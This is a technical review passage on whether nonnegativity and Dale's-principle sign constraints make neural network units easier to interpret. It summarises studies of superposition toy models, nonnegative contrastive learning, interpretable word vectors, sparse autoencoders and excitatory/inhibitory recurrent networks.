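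On/off pairs do not always save energy. For a network that represents a single variable I, Dorrell and colleagues show in *Convex Efficient Coding* that one channel is best if

probability that I = 0 > (average of I)² / average of I²

Suppose the variable I is sometimes zero and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. One channel is then the most efficient option if I is zero more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). This suggests that the counterexample matters less for features that are rarely present, although the result covers only one variable at a time and doesn't address mixing.

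The same paper proves that nonnegativity can determine which units a network has, even when the units are nonlinear. Rotating a set of activations replaces each unit with a blend of several but preserves the similarities between the network's responses to different inputs. If the units' activities vary widely enough in combination, though, every rotation that does more than reorder the units makes some activation negative. This is a reason to study single units, but it doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning, because units determined this way can still mix several meanings.

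### Which factors come apart

Real factors are rarely independent. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that neurons in linear networks can each represent a single factor even when the factors are dependent. In the first theorem, mixing was inefficient because both factors could reach their worst values at the same time. If they never do, a mixed unit needs only a smaller bias.

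Take two uncorrelated factors that each range from −1 to 1. Two pure units with weights of 1 need biases of 1 each, and the squares of the biases add up to 2. A mixed unit that outputs e₁ + e₂ + b replaces both and has the same variance as the two together, so it saves energy if b² is less than 2. The outcome depends on which pairs of values occur:

| Pairs of values that occur | Lowest value of e₁ + e₂ | b² for the mixed unit | Cheaper choice |
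|---|---|---|---|
| A full square | −2 | 4 | Pure units |
| A circle of radius 1 | −1.41 | 2 | A tie |
| A diamond with corners at ±1 on each axis | −1 | 1 | The mixed unit |

For these two factors, the circle in the table is the ellipse from the earlier condition on scattered sources. The data must enclose this ellipse for every unit to be pure. Correlation between the factors changes the ellipse's shape, but if every combination of extreme values occurs, pure units are always optimal, however strong the correlation.

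Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best linear network from pure to mixed. One point can matter this much because the theory assumes perfect reconstruction. When they let the network give up some accuracy to use less energy, it ignored very rare points. Across many datasets, their condition predicted which networks would mix, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

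They then tried nonlinear networks, which the theory doesn't cover. One network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With all combinations present, the hidden units separated the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused heavy mixing, while removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlating the two answers but keeping the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners, even when the answers were equally dependent in both cases. Results were similar in a nonlinear autoencoder, in recurrent ReLU networks (which feed their activity back into themselves), and in a network trained on realistic images. The image network restricted its units to a limited set of values instead of making them nonnegative, so that result isn't evidence about sign constraints in particular.

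In another of their simulations, a network tracked the positions of three objects that tended to appear near each other, and each unit followed only one object. An observer who knew about just two of the objects would have concluded that some units mixed them, because the units for the third object were correlated with both. A unit that looks polysemantic to an auditor may therefore represent only one thing, which the auditor hasn't measured.

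### More features than units

All of these theorems assume that the network has at least as many units as factors. A language model probably has far more features to track than units. If so, it can't have a separate unit for each feature, and some units must be polysemantic, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. But units can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a trained network that had fewer features than units and still had polysemantic units. The paper suggests that this happens because there are many more ways to encode features with overlapping sets of units than with separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping encoding.

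Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than it has room for. Their input x is a list of features, each between 0 and 1 and usually 0. The model compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a column Wᵢ of W, which is its direction in the compressed space. If only feature i is present, with a value of 1, and all features are equally important, the model's error is

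(1 − ReLU(Wᵢ·Wᵢ + bᵢ))² + Σ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term measures how well feature i survives compression. The sum measures interference, the extent to which absent features wrongly appear in the output. With no biases and no ReLU, the interference from each feature would be (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², so any overlap between directions would increase the error. With ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing because the output becomes zero, which is correct for an absent feature.

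Two features can therefore share one hidden number if their weights are 1 and −1. The first feature alone gives h = 1 and outputs of 1 and 0, and the second alone gives h = −1 and outputs of 0 and 1. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the model misses both, but this rarely happens when features are sparse. In training, linear models kept only as many features as they had dimensions. ReLU models stored sparse features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. At higher sparsity, they fitted five features into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon and used negative biases to remove the small positive overlaps.

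ReLU itself constrains activations to be nonnegative, but at the output of this model it makes superposition worthwhile. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 features, of which about 50 were present at a time. The model used superposition at every width they tested, representing more features than it had dimensions. Narrow models dropped some features entirely, while those above a critical width represented all of them.

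The compressed list h can still contain negative numbers in these experiments. In another version, Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to h, using ten features of varying importance and five hidden units. When features were present at least half the time, every unit had one meaning. When they were present 5 to 8% of the time, all five units had more than one meaning and together stored eight features. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different pair of units. Nonnegative activations were therefore not enough to give each unit one meaning. But this version has no penalty on activity or weights, so it doesn't test the full set of constraints that Whittington and colleagues propose.

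### What nonnegative weights would change

The toy model's weights can have either sign. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the model with nonnegative weights, so what follows is an inference from its equations.

The overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is a sum with one product for each hidden unit. If no weight is negative, no product is negative, so the overlap is zero only if the two features share no units. Whittington and colleagues use this fact to prove that, in their setting, the most efficient nonnegative code for categories gives each unit at most one category. Nonnegative weights also prevent two features from taking opposite directions, because their overlap would then be negative. Elhage and colleagues found that, without this constraint, features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions.

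Nonnegative weights would not rule out superposition, though. Five units form ten pairs, so ten features can each have a different pair, with a weight of 1 to both units in it and 0 to the rest. A feature's overlap with itself is 2, its overlap with a feature that shares one unit is 1, and its overlap with the others is 0. If every output has a bias of −1 and negative outputs are set to 0, a single feature at full strength produces 1 at its own output and 0 everywhere else. Five units then store ten features without a negative weight, and each unit responds to four of them.

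The code makes mistakes when more than one feature is present. If one feature uses units 1 and 2 and another uses units 3 and 4, activating both makes the feature for units 1 and 3 appear at full strength, along with three other absent features. The bias also erases any feature with a value of 0.5 or less. More generally, positive overlaps accumulate. If 50 features are present and each overlaps an absent one by 0.1, the overlaps add up to 5, whereas with random signs the total would typically have a magnitude of about 0.7. A negative bias can subtract the average interference but not its variation from one input to the next. Nonnegative weights should therefore make superposition harder to use, and a network under this constraint might have purer units, store fewer features, or make more errors.

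If the biases must be nonnegative too, no input to a ReLU can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the model is linear. A linear model does best by keeping the most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. Perpendicular nonnegative directions share no units, so each unit would represent exactly one feature, as long as the features differ in importance. With five units and ten features, the model would keep the five most important features and drop the others.

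## Are networks trained with nonnegative features or weights easier to read?

Researchers have trained networks with and without sign constraints on photographs, handwritten digits and text, and compared what the units respond to. Several comparisons that test nonnegative activations use contrastive learning, which trains a network on images without labels. The training program makes randomly distorted copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its features, and learns to give similar features to copies of the same image and dissimilar features to copies of different images.

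### Why ordinary contrastive features have no natural axes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, analyse a form of this training that minimises

loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here x is a distorted copy of an image, f(x) is its feature list, x⁺ is another distorted copy of the same image, and x⁻ is a distorted copy of a randomly drawn image. The dot multiplies matching entries of two feature lists and adds the results.

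Rotating all the feature lists together doesn't change any of their dot products, so it doesn't change the loss. Suppose a cat has features (1, 0) and a plane has features (0, 1). After a rotation of 45°, the cat has (0.71, 0.71) and the plane has (−0.71, 0.71). The second feature is now equally strong for both, and the first is positive for the cat and negative for the plane. Because the loss is the same, training does not favor the original features, which are easier to read.

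Wang and colleagues apply a ReLU to the network's final output, which rules out the rotated version because it contains a negative number. They also show that training then amounts to a form of NMF. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every possible distorted image. The entry for x and x′ is P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as copies of the same original and P(x) is the probability of drawing x. Symmetric NMF approximates such a table by FFᵀ, a nonnegative matrix times its own transpose. If the row of F for image x is √P(x) f(x), the squared error of one entry is

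P(x, x′)²/(P(x)P(x′)) − 2P(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + P(x)P(x′)(f(x)·f(x′))²

The first term does not depend on the network. Summed over all pairs, the other two terms are the two parts of the loss. Training on samples from the table therefore factorizes it, even though the table is far too large to write down.

This link lets results about NMF carry over. Wang and colleagues assume that images belong to hidden classes, which may be finer than the labels (a breed instead of "dog"), and that the two copies in a pair are independent draws from one class. One optimal solution then has a unit for each class, whose output is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to that class. This solution is unique, apart from the order of the units, if the separability condition from NMF holds, meaning that each class has at least one image that belongs to no other class.

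The proof starts from the fact that any other solution must be a rotation T of this one. A pure image has a single nonzero feature, so its rotated features are a multiple of one row of T. Those features must be nonnegative, so that row can't contain negative numbers. With a pure image for every class, all of T is nonnegative. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so T's inverse is also nonnegative, and a nonnegative matrix with a nonnegative inverse can only reorder and rescale the features.

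The condition does not appear to hold exactly in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A pure image should activate one unit, but every image activated at least two, and about 70% activated fewer than 20. In another test, Wang and colleagues drew each pair from the same labelled class, so there were ten true classes. Most of the activity fell on ten units, as the theory predicts.

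### Class consistency, and what it misses

In most of their experiments, about 90% of the nonnegative features were zero for any given image, while the ordinary features were almost never zero. They measured meaning by class consistency, which is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) repeated the comparison on three image collections and added two variants. One keeps only the strongest features of each image (top-k), and the other has learned gates that can switch features off.

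| Class consistency (%) | Ordinary | Nonnegative | Nonnegative, top-k | Nonnegative, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10.0 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.0 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 1.0 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 36.1 |

The ordinary features score exactly at chance, which this measure makes almost unavoidable. A signed feature is hardly ever exactly zero, so every image counts as activating it, and with ten equally sized classes the most common one holds 10% of the images. Entropy weighted by activation strength gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNet-100 it is 4.59 for ordinary features, as if each were spread evenly over 98 of the 100 classes, and 3.28 for nonnegative features, which corresponds to about 27 classes. Nonnegative features are more class-specific, but a typical one is still far from detecting a single class.

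A unit may be readable even if it doesn't respond to only one class. One that responds to blue sky has a clear meaning, but it scores badly on consistency because skies appear behind both birds and planes. Cui and colleagues regard such units as a fault in training. Two copies of a bird photograph push the sky feature up, and a bird paired with a plane pushes it down, so the feature never settles. In line with this explanation, the most frequently active units in the ungated network had the most erratic training signals and the lowest consistency. The gates suppress such features, which more than doubled consistency on ImageNet-100, but some of that gain may come from removing units that a person could have read.

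Wang and colleagues also measured how much information each feature carries that the others lack. For the 100 best features on ImageNet-100, the constraint raised this score from 0.69 to 3.87. The average over all features was 0.48 with the constraint and 0.47 without it, so the benefit is concentrated in a minority of features. On dSprites, a set of synthetic shapes with known factors, the information gap between the best and second-best units for each factor improved from 0.037 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the factors remained badly mixed.

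The nonnegativity constraint did not reduce accuracy. A simple classifier trained on the constrained network's representation reached 69.4% on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.7% for ordinary contrastive learning. That test followed the usual practice of discarding the network's last few layers, but the constraint applied only to the output of those layers. On that output, accuracy was 68.9% with the constraint and 66.8% without it. The quarter of the nonnegative features with the highest average activation did as well as the full set, so someone studying the classifier could ignore the rest.

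Some units are dead, meaning they output zero for every image. One network had 86 dead units out of 512. A ReLU unit whose input is always negative receives no training signal, so it cannot recover. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the ReLU output while computing the training signal from GELU, a similar but smooth function that still responds to negative inputs. This helped on the two CIFAR datasets but did worse than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100. Their consistency scores exclude dead units. Sparse autoencoders have dead units too, and *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) reports fewer of them after adding a contrastive loss to the autoencoder's nonnegative features.

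### Nonnegative weights, judged mostly by eye

Earlier researchers constrained weights instead of activations. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) describes a classifier that Chorowski and Zurada trained with nonnegative weights. Its hidden units detected characteristic parts of handwritten digits, and it was slightly less accurate than an unconstrained network.

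Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained small autoencoders on digits, faces, toys and news articles. The hidden units in both the constrained and unconstrained networks output numbers between 0 and 1 and had the same penalty for being active too often. The unconstrained network had ordinary weight decay, which adds (λ/2)w² to the loss for every weight w. The constrained network replaced this with (α/2)w² for negative weights only. This discouraged negative weights but did not forbid them, so the constrained network is not strictly a nonnegative-weight network.

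With 196 hidden units, the constrained network's digit features looked like strokes and dots, while many of the unconstrained network's features looked like blurred whole digits. Hoyer had found that plain NMF failed to produce parts on the ORL face images. On the same images, the constrained network's features contained recognisable eyes, noses and mouths, often several together, while NMF and an autoencoder with strictly nonnegative weights gave mostly whole faces. The researchers judged the features by eye and did not count how many were parts.

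Reconstruction error on the digits fell from 7.50 to 1.88 with the new penalty, compared with 2.81 for NMF. Some of the improvement may come from a lighter penalty. λ and α were both 0.003, so the two autoencoders penalized negative weights by the same amount, but the new one did not penalize positive weights. A better test of the constraint is a series of runs in which the researchers raised α from 0.003 to 0.3, which made the face features sparser and broke them up into smaller parts.

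For the news articles, the paper lists the 20 words with the largest weights into each of seven hidden units. One list begins with "grain", "wheat", "crop" and "corn", but also includes "earn" and "reuter". The seven units were chosen from 15 because their topics were distinguishable, so these examples don't show how readable a typical unit was.

*Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of penalty to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer that learns which combinations of visible values are probable. The machine's features for the ORL faces were small patches, whereas an ordinary one's covered the whole face. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to competition among each hidden unit's weights. If the unit is to be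 active a given fraction of the time, an increase in one weight must be offset by decreases in others, and many weights end up at zero because they can't go below it.

The same competition leaves surplus hidden units dead. Nguyen and colleagues consider this useful because the number of units still active gives an estimate of how many factors the data contain. They also suggest that doctors may find it easier to accept a risk factor that either contributes to a disease or does nothing than one that subtracts from it. That is a plausible reason to prefer nonnegative weights, but not evidence that doctors understand such models better.

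### Asking people to find the odd word out

Human tests of nonnegative features have used words more often than images. Word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec describe each word with 300 signed numbers learned from large collections of text. The individual numbers seldom mean anything to a reader. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell made sparse nonnegative vectors by applying NMF to a table of how often words occur together. They tested the vectors with word intrusion, a method first used on topic models.

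The test takes one dimension of the vectors and lists the four words with the highest values. It then adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the lower half of that dimension but in the top 10% of some other dimension. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. If the dimension has a clear meaning, the intruder stands out. A judge guessing at random is right 20% of the time.

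Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran this test on vectors from SPINE, an autoencoder that turns existing word vectors into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1. Its training penalises units whose average activation exceeds 0.15, and also penalises intermediate values, which pushes each activation towards 0 or 1. The weights can have either sign. The researchers compared SPINE's vectors with the originals and with those from SPOWV, an older method that also produces sparse, nonnegative vectors of the same length. They tested 300 dimensions of each set, and took the majority answer from three online workers on each question.

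| Intruders found (%) | From GloVe | From word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original signed vectors | 23.0 | 26.1 |
| SPOWV | 28.2 | 41.8 |
| SPINE | 68.4 | 74.8 |

People did little better than guessing when they looked for intruders using the original vectors, but they found most of them with SPINE. All three workers agreed on almost half the SPINE questions, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors. One of the strongest GloVe dimensions for the word "mathematics" has "robes", "tito" and "aviation" among its top words, while one of SPINE's has "theorem", "mathematical" and "equations".

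SPINE's vectors also matched or outperformed the originals on most practical tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, but were slightly worse at predicting which words people consider similar. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became even easier to interpret, but the vectors did much worse on the practical tasks. The dimensions were harder to interpret with 500 units.

SPOWV's results were weak even though its vectors are also sparse and nonnegative. Tuning may explain part of its gap with SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score that tracks human judgements of coherence, but ran SPOWV with its creators' recommended settings, which were chosen for predicting word similarity. The methods' constraints also differ. According to Subramanian and colleagues, SPOWV requires both its activations and the weights that rebuild the original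 vectors to be nonnegative, so, unlike SPINE, it can't reproduce the negative entries in a GloVe vector.

Later studies have mostly compared readable methods with each other. *Word Equations* (2020) labels each dimension with a word and shows judges the label as a hint. The hints made judges significantly better at finding intruders, and judges also did better with hints than they did on vectors from ordinary sparse coding. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) tested 200 dimensions of SPINE and of SINr-NR, a newer method based on communities of words in a network. People found intruders about equally often with both.

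Word intrusion measures only part of what an auditor needs. It tests a dimension's four strongest words, so a dimension that responds most to animals and a little less to tools would pass. A high score also doesn't guarantee that people can predict what a model built on these vectors will do, or find a flaw in it.

### Is it the sign or the sparsity?

Nearly all of these methods make features sparse as well as nonnegative, and sparsity might account for much of the benefit. Sparsity alone could determine the axes, because a penalty on absolute values favours pure units when only one factor is present at a time, as in the cat and plane example.

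Wang and colleagues tried such a penalty on ordinary contrastive features, but only 0.03% of the penalised features were zero, compared with about 70% of the nonnegative ones in the same experiment. ReLU is therefore a much easier way to get zeros. Because the penalty never produced sparse signed features, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been readable. Whittington and colleagues' ablation gives some evidence that sparsity is not enough, at least for factors that are nearly always active.

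Nonnegativity doesn't seem to be enough either. In Hoyer's NMF runs, all of them nonnegative, parts appeared only with enough sparseness. *A Fresh Look at Generalized Category Discovery through Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate sparsity penalty to nonnegative contrastive learning because training alone does not make the features sparse enough to separate known from new categories. More sparsity does not always help, though, and which features are zero apparently matters more than how many. In Cui and colleagues' table, keeping only the strongest nonnegative features lowered consistency slightly on two datasets and raised it slightly on the third. The gates did much better on ImageNet-100, even though they left a larger share of feature dimensions active than the ungated network did.

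The cleanest way to separate the effect of the sign constraint from that of sparsity is to fix the number of active features and change only the rule about signs. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders for four language models. The usual TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which in practice leaves only positive ones. AbsTopK keeps the k activations furthest from zero, with their signs. With k = 2, the values 3, −5, 1 and 2 become 3, 0, 0 and 2 under TopK, and 3, −5, 0 and 0 under AbsTopK.

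The signed version reconstructed the models' activity more accurately at most levels of sparsity. It was also slightly better for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its features). In the language model Qwen3-4B, steering with signed features raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for nonnegative ones, and did slightly less damage to general knowledge. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed less accurately than TopK on another language model and on an image model, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results. It also notes that allowing negative values effectively doubles the capacity of the dictionary (the autoencoder's set of features) without adding parameters. Comparing the two methods at the same number of active features is therefore not entirely fair.

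Neither reconstruction nor steering measures how easily a person can read a feature. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A nonnegative autoencoder would need an on/off pair to represent this. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such pairs take up twice as much of the dictionary and can split one coherent concept into two units that are never active together. But each of those units would have a single meaning, while the signed feature has two opposite meanings. If the negative end of a signed feature were unrelated to the positive end, the feature would be polysemantic. A word-intrusion test could measure how often that happens by drawing separate questions from each end and then asking judges whether the two ends are opposites.

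## Do separate excitatory and inhibitory units produce clearer circuits?

Making features and weights nonnegative removes subtraction, and researchers hope that each unit will then have one meaning. A Dale network keeps subtraction but restricts it to inhibitory units. If this helps, it should make the connections easier to interpret, so that someone tracing a circuit could see which units promote a decision and which suppress it.

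### Two groups that compete

Much of the evidence comes from a task that neuroscientists also give to monkeys. A network receives two noisy signals and must report which is stronger. One circuit that can do this has two groups of units, each of which excites itself and inhibits the other. With one unit per group and signals of 1.1 and 0.9, the units might update as follows:

h₁ ← max(0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂ + 1.1, 0)

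h₂ ← max(0.6h₂ − 0.6h₁ + 0.9, 0)

Both units start at zero. After one step they are at 1.1 and 0.9, and after three steps at about 1.36 and 0.64. By the seventh step h₂ is back at zero, while h₁ is rising toward 2.75. Researchers call this circuit winner-take-all because it amplifies a small difference until only one unit is active.

Each unit in this example breaks Dale's principle because its weight to itself is 0.6 and its weight to the other unit is −0.6. Splitting each unit into an excitatory and an inhibitory copy with the same inputs fixes this. The excitatory copy then drives its own group, and the inhibitory copy suppresses the other group.

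In 2016, Song and colleagues looked for this kind of structure by training recurrent networks of 100 units on the task, one without a sign constraint and one with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units. They then examined the 25 units whose responses differed most between trials that ended in one choice and trials that ended in the other. In the Dale network, units that preferred different choices interacted mainly through the inhibitory units. Every unit was connected to every other at the start of training, but excitatory units that preferred different choices ended up with fewer connections to each other.

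The unconstrained network formed the same two groups, with strong excitation among units that preferred the same choice and strong inhibition between units that preferred different ones. The circuit therefore did not require Dale's principle, but the constraint made the inhibition easier to locate, because all of it came from 20 labelled units instead of from negative weights scattered across the network.

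The constraint did not give each unit one meaning, either. In a harder task, a Dale network judged either the motion or the colour of a pattern of dots, depending on a cue. Many of its units responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. In a memory task, the network had to compare the frequencies of two stimuli a few seconds apart. Some units were more active for higher first frequencies during the first stimulus, but less active for them by the time the second arrived. What an excitatory unit's activity represents can reverse within a trial, even though the unit always excites the units it connects to.

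### Letting training choose the signs

Song and colleagues decided in advance which units would be excitatory. Wang and colleagues, whose Dale networks learn their signs during training, call their design EISep. Its recurrent weights are

W = ReLU(W₀)D

where W₀ is a matrix of free numbers and D, as in Song and colleagues' networks, holds the units' signs. A unit has two trainable scores, one for being excitatory and one for being inhibitory. At each training step, the program adds random noise to both scores and computes

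sign = tanh(5 × (excitatory score − inhibitory score))

A difference of 0.5 gives a sign of 0.99. A difference near zero gives an intermediate value, but all the weights leaving the unit are still multiplied by the same number, so the unit satisfies Dale's principle throughout. A penalty on near-zero differences makes the signs settle within the first quarter of training. After training, the higher score determines the sign.

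The constraint applies only to the connections among the hidden units. Output weights can have either sign, so an excitatory unit in EISep may raise one output and lower another. Song and colleagues constrained the output weights too.

In the main test, a single network of 64 units had to learn 20 tasks, such as reporting the direction of a signal, reporting the opposite direction, or deciding after a delay whether two stimuli matched. EISep averaged 97.0%, compared with 96.5% for an unconstrained network and 83% for the best of several earlier Dale networks. When the researchers gave the unconstrained network starting weights like EISep's, it averaged 97.05%, marginally above EISep's 96.99%, although they write that this version fails to match EISep. So Dale's principle neither improved nor reduced accuracy on these tasks.

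Wang and colleagues also trained networks to choose the stronger of two signals. In EISep, the weights within each group were mostly excitatory and those between the groups mostly inhibitory, as in the winner-take-all circuit. The unconstrained network showed no clear difference between the weights within groups and those between them.

This conflicts with the 2016 result, perhaps because the researchers selected units differently. Song and colleagues displayed the most selective quarter of units. Wang and colleagues put a unit in a group if its average responses to the two kinds of trial differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, a low threshold. If a few strongly selective units carry out the competition in an unconstrained network, averaging them with many weakly selective ones could hide it. Both kinds of network would then contain the circuit, and EISep's advantage would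 be that more of the network takes part in it.

For the network that learned 20 tasks, the researchers used two clustering algorithms to divide the units into groups, then computed signed modularity. This is how much more positive weight lies inside the groups than expected by chance, minus the same excess for negative weight. EISep scored highest with both algorithms. The earlier Dale networks scored lower, so obeying Dale's principle is not enough to produce this much modularity, although those networks had also learned the tasks less well.

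### Where the zeros come from

EISep is also much sparser than the other networks. Wang and colleagues count a weight as negligible if its size is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of all the weight sizes. Setting these weights to zero barely changed EISep's performance. The researchers suggest that separating excitation from inhibition encourages this sparsity, but the ReLU in the formula is a simpler explanation.

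The entries of W₀ start as random numbers centred on zero, so ReLU removes about half the connections before training begins. By the paper's measure, the starting network is about 52% sparse, compared with about 5% for ordinary random weights. The removed connections can't come back because their gradient is zero, as with a dead ReLU unit.

The ablations point the same way:

| Version | Obeys Dale's principle | ReLU on the weights | Much sparser than the unconstrained network |
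|---|---|---|---|
| EISep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs chosen at random and fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | Yes | No | No |
| A separate sign for every weight | No | Yes | Yes |

Weights that pass through a ReLU become sparse whether or not the network obeys Dale's principle. The zeros at the start are apparently not essential, since another version began with positive weights and ended up about as sparse. Presumably, any weight that training pushed below zero stayed there.

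Gao and colleagues found small circuits in their sparse language models, which suggests that sparse weights help with interpretability. But a designer can get sparse weights without Dale's principle.

Wang and colleagues do not report modularity for the ablated versions, so it is unclear whether modularity depends on Dale's principle. A clustering algorithm can find groups even in random connections, and those groups tend to look stronger when there are fewer connections. The version with a separate sign for every weight might therefore score as high as EISep. Shuffling EISep's weights and measuring modularity again would show how much of its score comes from sparsity.

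### Learning in sequence

The evidence that the Dale constraint helps is stronger for networks that learn one task after another. Training on a new task often overwrites what a network learned before. Wang and colleagues trained networks on four tasks in turn and repeated the cycle ten times. The tasks required choosing either the stronger or the weaker of two signals, with or without a delay.

EISep forgot less than the unconstrained network, even when a penalty made the unconstrained network similarly sparse. It also outperformed the version with a separate sign for every weight, which is more flexible and can be just as sparse. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that giving each unit a single sign has an effect that the ReLU does not.

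One of these experiments tested whether a change to the weights has a predictable effect. The researchers recorded how the weights changed when a network switched from choosing the stronger signal after a delay to choosing the weaker one. They then added this change to a network that had just learned to choose the stronger signal without a delay. As they scaled up the change, EISep shifted towards choosing the weaker signal, but the unconstrained network did not. An overseer would like to edit a model this way. However, the prediction didn't require understanding the circuit. The ReLU on the weights could also have caused the difference between the networks, because the experiment compared only EISep and the unconstrained network.

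### Landing a spacecraft

Wang and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and to make a simulated robot run (HalfCheetah). Each agent had two networks, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future rewards. The table gives each arrangement's best average reward across nine combinations of learning rates.

| Network with the Dale constraint | Lunar Lander | HalfCheetah |
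|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.9 | 1,687 |
| Actor only | 10.1 | 2,020 |
| Critic only | 102.6 | 4,332 |
| Both | 133.9 | 3,871 |

Most of the gain came from constraining the critic. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the critic benefits because it learns partly from its own predictions, which makes its training unstable. An auditor would probably care more about the actor, since it decides what the agent does. Constraining the actor alone made the lander perform slightly worse.

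The signs are also harder to interpret in HalfCheetah, where the networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gates that control its memory. Their hidden units output numbers between −1 and 1, so an "excitatory" unit can inhibit other units when its output is negative.

For Lunar Lander, the researchers defined phases of flight by hand, such as braking and preparing to touch down. A statistical model divided each agent's internal activity into a few recurring states without seeing these phases. The states matched the phases better in EISep than in the unconstrained agent, whose activity had collapsed into an oscillation that repeated about every four steps.

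This could make an agent easier to monitor, but the two agents were not equally skilled. At the learning rates used for this comparison, EISep's average reward was 45 and the unconstrained agent's was −6. The unconstrained agent tended to hover near the ground and rarely reached the landing phases, so its activity had less to represent. A fairer comparison would use agents that fly equally well.

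Wang and colleagues describe structure that a researcher can see in a weight matrix, as do Song and colleagues. Neither group tested whether people understand Dale networks better, or asked anyone to use that structure to predict a network's behaviour or find a fault in it.

### Signs in networks without the constraint

Networks might also separate the signs to some extent without being forced to. *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, a paper by Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured how close ordinary image classifiers come to obeying Dale's principle. Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper defines its Dale index as the share of a unit's outgoing weights that are positive or the share that are negative, whichever is larger. A unit with 700 positive weights and 300 negative ones has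 an index of 0.7, and a unit that obeys Dale's principle has an index of 1. The index is close to 0.5 in an untrained network and rises during training.

Among networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, the more accurate ones had a higher average index for the weights into the output layer. The researchers then deleted either the positive or the negative weights into an output unit, which represents one class of object, and generated images that excited the unit as much as possible. Deleting the positive weights removed objects and coarse shapes from the images, while deleting the negative weights mainly changed the background textures. This difference was stronger in networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images and also appeared in networks trained without labels.

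Part of this result is almost unavoidable. If activations can't be negative, only positive weights can raise a class's score. Once those weights are deleted, the highest-scoring image is one that keeps the units with negative weights inactive, and there is no reason for it to contain the object. The effect of deleting the negative weights is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't link them to backgrounds.

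The division disappeared when the activations were not rectified. Papernotes identifies the function in that test as tanh, which has a symmetry that ReLU lacks and that can explain the result. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, so any excitatory unit in a tanh network could just as well be inhibitory.

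### Output weights are relative

Even in a ReLU network, the signs of the weights into the output layer need care. A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a unit with activation a has weights of 2, 1 and −3 to the classes "cat", "dog" and "plane". Adding 4 to each weight gives 6, 5 and 1. This raises every score by 4a, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by exp(4a) and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 3 from the original weights gives −1, −2 and −6, which also produce the same probabilities.

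The same unit can thus have mixed, entirely positive or entirely negative weights, and its Dale index can change from 0.67 to 1 without changing the network's predictions. More generally, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between classes matter, such as the 5 by which this unit favours "cat" over "plane". A negative output weight may therefore mean only that the unit supports that class less than others, rather than that it provides evidence against it.

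In practice, training tends to settle on one of these equivalent versions. With the standard loss for classifiers, the gradient of the weight from a unit to class k is

a × (probability of k − target for k)

where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each add up to 1, so the changes to a unit's outgoing weights add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the total of those weights stays at its starting value, which is usually small, and weight decay shrinks it further. A positive weight then means that the unit supports a class more than it supports the average class.

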